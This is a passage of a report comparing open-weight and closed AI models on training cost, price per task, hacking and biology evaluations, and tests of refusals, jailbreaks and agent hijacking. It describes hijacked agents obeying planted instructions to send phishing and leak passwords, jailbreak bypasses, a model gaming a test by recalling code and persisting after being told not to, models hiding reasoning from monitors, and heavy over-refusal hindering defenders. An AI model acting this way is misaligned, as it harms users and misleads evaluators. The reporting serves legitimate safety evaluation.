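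The public evidence is limited, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published everything behind its accusation, and the accused companies have either disputed the claims or not confirmed them. DeepSeek says its base model picked up OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages. This could well be true, since such text is common online, and its spread also makes copying hard to prove from a model's style. Epoch AI describes one attempt, called "slop forensics", which compares the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Claude trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

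Anthropic's strongest evidence would be its own usage records. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each had about 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to distill R1 into smaller models. Even at $20 per million tokens, the current price of Claude Opus 5.5's output, those 100 billion tokens would have cost MiniMax $2 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

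Epoch AI tried to work out how much computing distillation can save:

- **R1 and Qwen.** The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions did as well as models with several times more pretraining compute on GPQA, a science test, and with hundreds of times more or beyond on MATH.
- **Olmo 3.** This open model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
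- **OpenAI's mini models.** These probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. It says the Qwen experiment may be too favourable a test because DeepSeek had access to R1's probabilities for every token, while a customer of a closed model sees only text. This objection seems mistaken, because DeepSeek trained the Qwen models on R1's written solutions, as a customer could. The more important difference is that R1's solutions included its full reasoning, while OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' reasoning.

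Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. A small student model can't learn everything its teacher can do. The version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Students may also do well on tests that resemble their training and badly on others, which would fit the open models' weaker results on private tests. And imitation is only the first step of post-training. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that a developer with a set of another model's answers still has "A TON of work" to do, including extensive reinforcement learning, before its model gets near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for either model to have been trained on its outputs. If so, distillation from Fable 5 can't explain why Kimi K3 scored so close to it in July, although earlier Claude models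 may have helped.

If the distillation accusations are true, an open developer's training bill is low partly because Anthropic or OpenAI had already paid for some of the work. The savings from distillation overlap with the savings from training later, because the yearly efficiency gain already includes what later developers learned from earlier models. Multiplying the two together would therefore count some of the savings twice.

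### Price per token and cost per task

For most users, the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training it. Services charge separately for new input, for output (including the reasoning trace) and for cached input, which is text the service has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. CAISI used these prices, in dollars per million tokens, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026:

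| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the job. For a 1,000-token summary of a 10,000-token document, V4 Pro costs 2.1 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 1.2 cents. For an agent that reads 400,000 new tokens, rereads 19.6 million cached ones and writes 300,000, V4 Pro costs about $2.02 and GPT-5.4 mini about $3.12, mostly because DeepSeek charges so little for cached input. These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do.

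Failed attempts add to the cost. If a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, the average cost of a solved task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $4 per solved task, while one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33. Someone also has to check the answers, which can easily cost more than the tokens.

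Studies of cost per task have reached very different conclusions about open models:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek's best model and an American model of similar performance, on 13 benchmarks | American model 35% cheaper on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, on 7 benchmarks | V4 Pro between 53% cheaper and 41% dearer, and cheaper on 5 |
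| AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on hacking tasks | $0.28 and $12.50 per task |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on hacking tasks | $6.12 and $15.17 per task |

The choice of closed model explains much of the disagreement. In 2026, CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 Pro on public benchmarks and didn't cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared open models with older closed flagship models that were about as good at hacking. AISI's figures therefore show how much cheaper an ability has become since a leading closed model first had it. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a buyer choosing between current models, and it found that V4 Pro is usually somewhat cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini. In 2025, CAISI had found the opposite for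 DeepSeek's models of that time.

CAISI's 2026 cost comparison and AISI's include only tasks that both models solved (on every attempt, in AISI's case). This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the cost of failures, which would count against whichever model fails more often. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models on other services, so its real costs may have differed.

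AISI also reports the cost of a run of 100 million tokens, which was about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro was about 70 times cheaper than Opus for the same number of tokens, but 45 times cheaper per solved task. If the mix of cached and new tokens was similar, V4 Pro needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus to solve a task.

Open models also differ greatly in cost. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost per task on its main index of $0.04 for V4 Pro, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.94 for Kimi K3. Among closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.80. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 with its fallback model. Kimi K3, the best open model, thus cost about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best closed models, and over 20 times as much as V4 Pro.

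Token prices can be a poor guide to what a task costs, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it is a third cheaper than Kimi K3, according to Franzen. Willison notes that its token prices are the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $2.11 per task at launch, more than double K3's figure in July. The firm's index had changed in the meantime, so the increase may partly reflect longer tasks. K3.1 Pro also used 150 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 87 million for models in its price range. Opus 5.5 still cost 2.8 times as much per task, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree, so Opus must have used even more tokens or more of the expensive kinds.

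On the current version of the index, K3.1 Pro's cost has risen to $3.68 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. Each task takes 38.6 minutes on average. Moonshot's Highspeed version of the model takes 16.3 minutes and costs $4.42. Moonshot charges twice as much for new input and output in the Highspeed version, but the cost per task is only 20% higher, probably because cached input costs the same in both versions and makes up much of the bill.

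Users can also run open weights on their own machines, but this saves money with a large model only if it is used heavily. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at one byte per weight. These cost $70 an hour, even when idle, at the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed. Moonshot would charge the same for 7 million output tokens, so a user would need to generate about 1,900 tokens a second to break even. That is about 25 conversations running continuously at once, at the 77 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured on Moonshot's service. The break-even point is somewhat lower in practice because Moonshot also charges for input, but a company with only occasional work for the model would do better to use Moonshot's service.

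## Tests of hacking and biology capability

The low prices of open models help attackers as well as businesses. Government institutes and research groups have therefore tested how much the leading open and closed models could contribute to an attack. They have published a lot about hacking but much less about biology.

### Short tasks and simulated networks

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, or weakness in software, and then build an exploit that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking therefore apply mainly to building exploits and carrying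 out whole attacks.

AISI tests models on short tasks and long attacks. Each short task requires a particular skill, such as analysing a program or breaking weak cryptography, and the model usually has to retrieve hidden text, called a flag, from a target system. For its July 2026 study, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new models with old ones. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require ten or more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

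AISI tests how well models carry out long attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. It runs each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and records how many steps the model completes.

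Small differences in reliability have a large effect over a long chain of steps. If a model had the same chance p of getting past each step, it would finish all 32 with probability p³². That is about one run in ten at p = 93%, and about two in three at p = 98.7%. The real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can try again after a mistake, but the calculation shows how two models with similar scores on short tasks can perform very differently on a range.

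The Last Ones is easier than a well-defended network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also designed the range so that there is always a route to the goal. A real attacker would first have to get into the network. A model that completes the range can probably attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it access, but the result doesn't show that it could get past a competent security team.

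### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

On the short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones, then made little further progress. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

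V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside AISI's estimate. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model for hacking even at release. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks, and the upper end of the estimate applies only to GLM-5.2.

AISI treats the wider gap on long attacks as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long job on track. GLM-5.2's low score on PortBench, which has long programming tasks unrelated to hacking, somewhat supports the second explanation. The security-testing company Irregular saw a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the model did best on short technical tasks and less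 well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research into real software.

CAISI reached much the same conclusion as AISI with different tests. It put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, although it put the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. By CAISI's measure, then, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. It was still well behind the best closed models of the time, which CAISI tested without their filters. The scores are percentages:

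| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (finding flags) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

In 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models depended heavily on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 15 points below GPT-5 on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, and 33 points below it on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored slightly higher on Cybench than the closed model Claude Opus 4 (49.5% compared with 46.9%).

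Another study rated hacking tasks by how long they take people, with the help of ten security professionals. It found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind closed frontier models, according to 4o4-ai.

### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten runs.

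K3 looks closer to the frontier when models are compared by the date of the first completion. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April. It succeeded in three runs out of ten, and GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). K3 came out about three months after Mythos Preview and succeeded in one run out of ten. That result shows only that K3 can sometimes complete the attack, so the average number of steps it completes is a better measure of its reliability.

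The institutes also used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The testers tell the model about each vulnerability and score how many of 16 milestones its exploit reaches. The most serious milestone is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points means little. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

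K3 did not reach the most serious milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20. Bad luck is unlikely to explain K3's result, because a model that could reach the milestone on 7% of such tasks would have only about a 5% chance of missing it on all 41.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so they measured more capability than a member of the public could easily get from the closed models. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's filters may find a weaker open model more useful.

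### GLM-5.3 and the difference between finding and exploiting flaws

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding vulnerabilities. The company reported a CyberGym score of 84.5%, higher than Claude Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

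The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models already score about as high as the test's flaws allow. A narrow lead on CyberGym therefore means little. Fable 5 may also have lost points if its fallback model answered part of the test. On ExploitBench, which leaves more room for improvement, GLM-5.3 trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Z.ai's own figures.

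Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks in much the same way as its general index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If open models had followed the old trend six months late, they would have matched Mythos Preview in about May 2027. Matching it sooner would take a similar jump by an open developer.

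Open models may be closer to the frontier at finding vulnerabilities, although the evidence is patchy. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms. Earlier tools may already have found most of curl's other vulnerabilities.

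The security company Semgrep tested how well models find one type of flaw, using a score that is lowered by both missed flaws and false alarms. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. The software around the model therefore affected the score more than the choice between GLM-5.2 and Claude.

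Researchers disagreed about how much GLM-5.3 should worry people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would make the threat grow much faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replies that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to reach the most serious milestone on ExploitBench. But K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained for security work.

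Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 more directly in October, using security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open model can build exploits for current, widely used software. It provides little evidence about whether the model can find new flaws, because the fixes gave it clues about where the flaws were.

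### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

By December, AISI had built harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three of them. AISI tested Mythos 5, which came out in June, without its safeguards. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. Kimi refused nothing, although Moonshot says it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The detailed results below come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

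| Range | Situation | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with basic protections, including antivirus software | 3 of 10 runs completed; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 runs completed; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside the network, without any passwords | 1 of 10 runs completed | None completed; step 21 of 23 at best |
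| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no known route in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi's extra completion on Doing Life is not evidence that it is the better model. If two models each had a 25% chance of completing a run, their totals would differ by at least one in about four comparisons out of five. The average step counts are more informative because they include partial progress, and they are close too. But AISI cautions that tests of this size can't rule out modest differences. On Zero Energy, for example, a model with a 22% success rate would have about a 5% chance of failing all 12 attempts.

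The new ranges still have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also did not test exploit development, which Kimi K3 had done badly at in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro might therefore match Mythos 5 at moving through a company's network but still be well behind at building browser exploits.

Newer closed models are already further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a route, so the models had to find one that its staff did not know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious, reporting that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The two evaluators probably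 set different standards for a secure target.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Counting from Mythos 5 may understate the lag. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April, and ten runs on a range can't reliably separate two models this close. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well, Kimi K3.1 Pro was six and a half months behind at launch and nearly seven when its weights were released. Either way, an open model matched the spring's jump in capability on long attacks months sooner than the old trend implied.

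### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, its developer can let defenders use the model to find and fix weaknesses, while filters and monitoring make it harder for attackers to use. Once an open model has the same ability, anyone can use it without those protections.

Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic began in April to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The extra spending may explain much of this increase, since older models might have found many of the same flaws. Even so, the organisations learned about the flaws while Anthropic still controlled the model. If Kimi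 K3.1 Pro is the first open model at that level, they had about seven months before anyone could download one.

Not everyone benefits fully from this time. Organisations without early access can prepare only in general ways, such as improving their basic security, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help an attacker reach people who have not yet received it. A second closed developer can also shorten the head start. Axios pointed out that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview within a month, although GPT-5.5 also had safeguards.

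Open models can also become more capable while the lag stays steady. If the best closed models have ability C(t) at time t and the lag is L months, the best open models have ability C(t − L), so they improve as fast as the closed models did L months earlier.

AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure METR also uses. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The newer estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether a new, faster trend has begun.

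Suppose open models always trail closed models by five months. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open models can (2^(5/8)). If it doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks about 2.1 times as long (2^(5/4.7)). Over a year at the faster rate, the tasks that open models can handle would become almost six times as long. Defenders would still have five months to prepare, but for a larger increase in capability.

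The hacking capability of open models rose quickly in 2026. In June, the best one usually got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones, a test on a weakly defended network. By November, an open model could sometimes complete an attack on a network with antivirus software and other basic protections. AISI expects open models to match today's closed frontier models, some of which can solve Zero Energy, during 2027.

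### Biology

The evidence on biology is much weaker. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That article relies on another outlet's account and gives no scores. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing.

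GLM-5.2 was only four points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions, so a small gap in biology is plausible. But doing well on exam questions is different from helping someone carry out an experiment. Some developers test for more practical knowledge. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which describes its safety testing, lists tests on troubleshooting virology experiments, laboratory protocols and tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down). Comparing open and closed models would require giving both the same tests under the same conditions.

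CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several American models sensitive biology questions. It scored only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A model could score highly by giving detailed but wrong answers, so the results are evidence about safeguards but provide almost no evidence about ability.

Biology is also harder to test than hacking. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a simulated network, but checking whether biological advice works requires people to try it in a laboratory, which could be too risky with dangerous pathogens. Written answers are a weak substitute because they don't show how much a model would help someone who lacks laboratory skills. The lag in hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

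## Tests of refusals and resistance to manipulation

A model's willingness to help with an attack is separate from its ability to do so, and testers measure willingness in at least four ways. All the tests below use the model's weights as the developer released them.

- Refusal: the tester asks plainly for something harmful and counts how often the model complies.
- Resistance to jailbreaks: the tester makes similar requests using prompts written to get past the refusals.
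- Resistance to agent hijacking: the user has an innocent task, but an attacker has planted instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. The tester counts how often the agent obeys the attacker.
- Usefulness: the tester grades how much an answer would actually help, because a model can stop refusing and still write something vague or wrong.

A model can do well on tests of refusals and badly on tests of resistance to manipulation, or the reverse, so a single safety score can be misleading. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which collects evidence relevant to the EU's code of practice for AI, keeps the measures separate. It grades responses to hacking requests on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. It also includes legitimate security questions that a model should answer. Without them, a model that refused everything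 would get a perfect score despite being useless to a defender.

The protection a refusal rate gives also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model complies with 8% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses one request will tend to refuse similar ones. The developer of a closed model may notice repeated attempts and ban the account, while someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can keep trying.

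### DeepSeek's models in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to manipulate than American ones. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, but with a common jailbreak it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

In CAISI's tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's passwords, all in a simulated environment. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since it would be the same if the rates were 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. Even a 12% rate would matter to a company that lets an agent read its email.

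The American models could be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes varied sharply between models and did not consistently fall as capability rose. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that a model's resistance to hijacking partly carries over from one attack to another, so ranking models by it makes some sense.

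DeepSeek's own safety assessment, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, was more favourable. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior with DeepSeek's risk control system added. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous content, and that better reasoning could make harmful plans more workable.

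DeepSeek and CAISI could both be right. GPT-4o was older than CAISI's reference models, which included GPT-5, and was probably easier to match. DeepSeek's best rating also depends on a system-level safeguard, and anyone who runs the downloaded weights has to supply their own.

### GLM-5.2 and the difference between a request and a task

CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
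|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most of them |
| The same requests with a public jailbreak | Still refused most of them |
| Building exploits as an agent | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often, and in more detail, than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking with public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed US models |

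The hacking requests were 30 single messages, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used whichever worked best against it. It measured how detailed each answer was by checking for keywords relevant to the request. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so counting only refusals would overstate what an attacker gained from the jailbreak. As with the biology questions, the keyword check doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

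The agent test used ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before the model or its filters stopped the work, up to a limit of 300. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

GLM-5.2 therefore refuses openly malicious requests but does closely related technical work when malicious intent isn't obvious. Refusing all such work would be a poor solution, because security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and their requests look much like an attacker's. A closed developer can verify customers' identities and give approved ones more access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but people can run GLM-5.2 privately without any identity check.

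This difference probably also explains why another evaluator found no refusals. According to The Next Web, SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). CAISI's hacking requests stated their malicious purpose, and SaferAI's tasks may not have. Claude Opus 4.7 refused constantly in the same evaluation, which protects well against attackers but could also hinder defenders who do similar work.

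CAISI tested hijacking by placing each model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The test paired four malicious tasks with three places to plant the instructions, giving twelve combinations. For each combination, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks and another set to measure that attack's success. Using the same scenarios for both would have overstated the attacks' success, because some would have done well by luck.

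Public attacks are a fairly easy test because developers can train against them. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 did worse than the closed US models against these attacks, but CAISI ran the automated test with only one malicious task and one place to plant the instructions, so the ranking is less certain.

### Later Chinese models

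Later open models show the same pattern of refusing requests but attempting tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 offensive hacking scenarios in a test by Irregular. Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise made no refusals when tested on AISI's simulated networks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but that a simple bypass overcame these refusals.

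Z.ai and Anthropic give very different accounts of GLM-5.3's safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model in September and wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

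Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. Its result is plausible, though, since Irregular also found no refusals in its test. Part of the disagreement may be about which safeguards to count, since the screening and monitoring on Z.ai's service don't apply to copies run privately. A fair test of Z.ai's claims would run GLM-5.3 both on the company's service and from the downloaded weights.

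### What reasoning traces give away

Reasoning models can also reveal harmful material in their reasoning traces, before they give a final answer. A model might work through the details of a dangerous request in its trace and then refuse. A test that scores only the final answer would count this as a success, although anyone who can see the trace already has the details.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared R1 and its distilled versions with OpenAI's closed o3-mini. They found that the R1 models were less safe than o3-mini and their reasoning raised greater safety concerns than their final answers. They also found that distilled models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from, apparently because learning to imitate R1's solutions had weakened some of the earlier safety training.

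*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve reasoning models and examined their traces separately from their answers. The models could be made safer without further training by controlling how much they reasoned, including by having them skip the reasoning. However, skipping it makes the models worse at hard problems, because they rely on reasoning to solve them.

Harmful traces are a bigger problem for open models because users can read the whole trace. The developer of a closed model can show only a summary, as OpenAI did with o1, and can filter the summary too. When OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights in 2025, it warned in the model card that the model's reasoning could contain material that did not meet OpenAI's usual safety standards, and advised developers to filter the traces before showing them to users.

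OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to keep undesirable reasoning out of its traces. A model penalised for such reasoning may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it, which would make its trace less useful for spotting misbehaviour.

In its 2026 work on GLM-5.3, the company Irregular asked the model to find vulnerabilities that testers had added to open-source programs. Irregular reviewed the transcripts and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. The model could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, so its score overstated how well it could find unfamiliar flaws. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had seen closed models do this too.

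Outputting code from memory broke no rules in the original test. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to do this, and it repeatedly did so anyway. A hijacking test would have missed the problem because no attacker was involved, and a test that marked only final answers would have missed it too. Irregular advises companies to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions and results. Companies can read an open model's full trace themselves, but may depend on the developer to read a closed model's.

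### State narratives

CAISI also measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Its 2025 test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the news site i-HLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models.

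Kimi K2 Thinking varied even more by language. CAISI scored each model by the average share of party talking points its answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would therefore have missed most of this agreement. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

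This behaviour probably arises because Chinese developers train their models to satisfy Chinese rules; open release doesn't explain it. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster told reporters that these rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Because the behaviour is in the weights, it remains when someone runs the model outside China. Open release does make the behaviour easier to study, since outsiders can test the model without a Chinese company's filters in between.

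### Is openness the cause?

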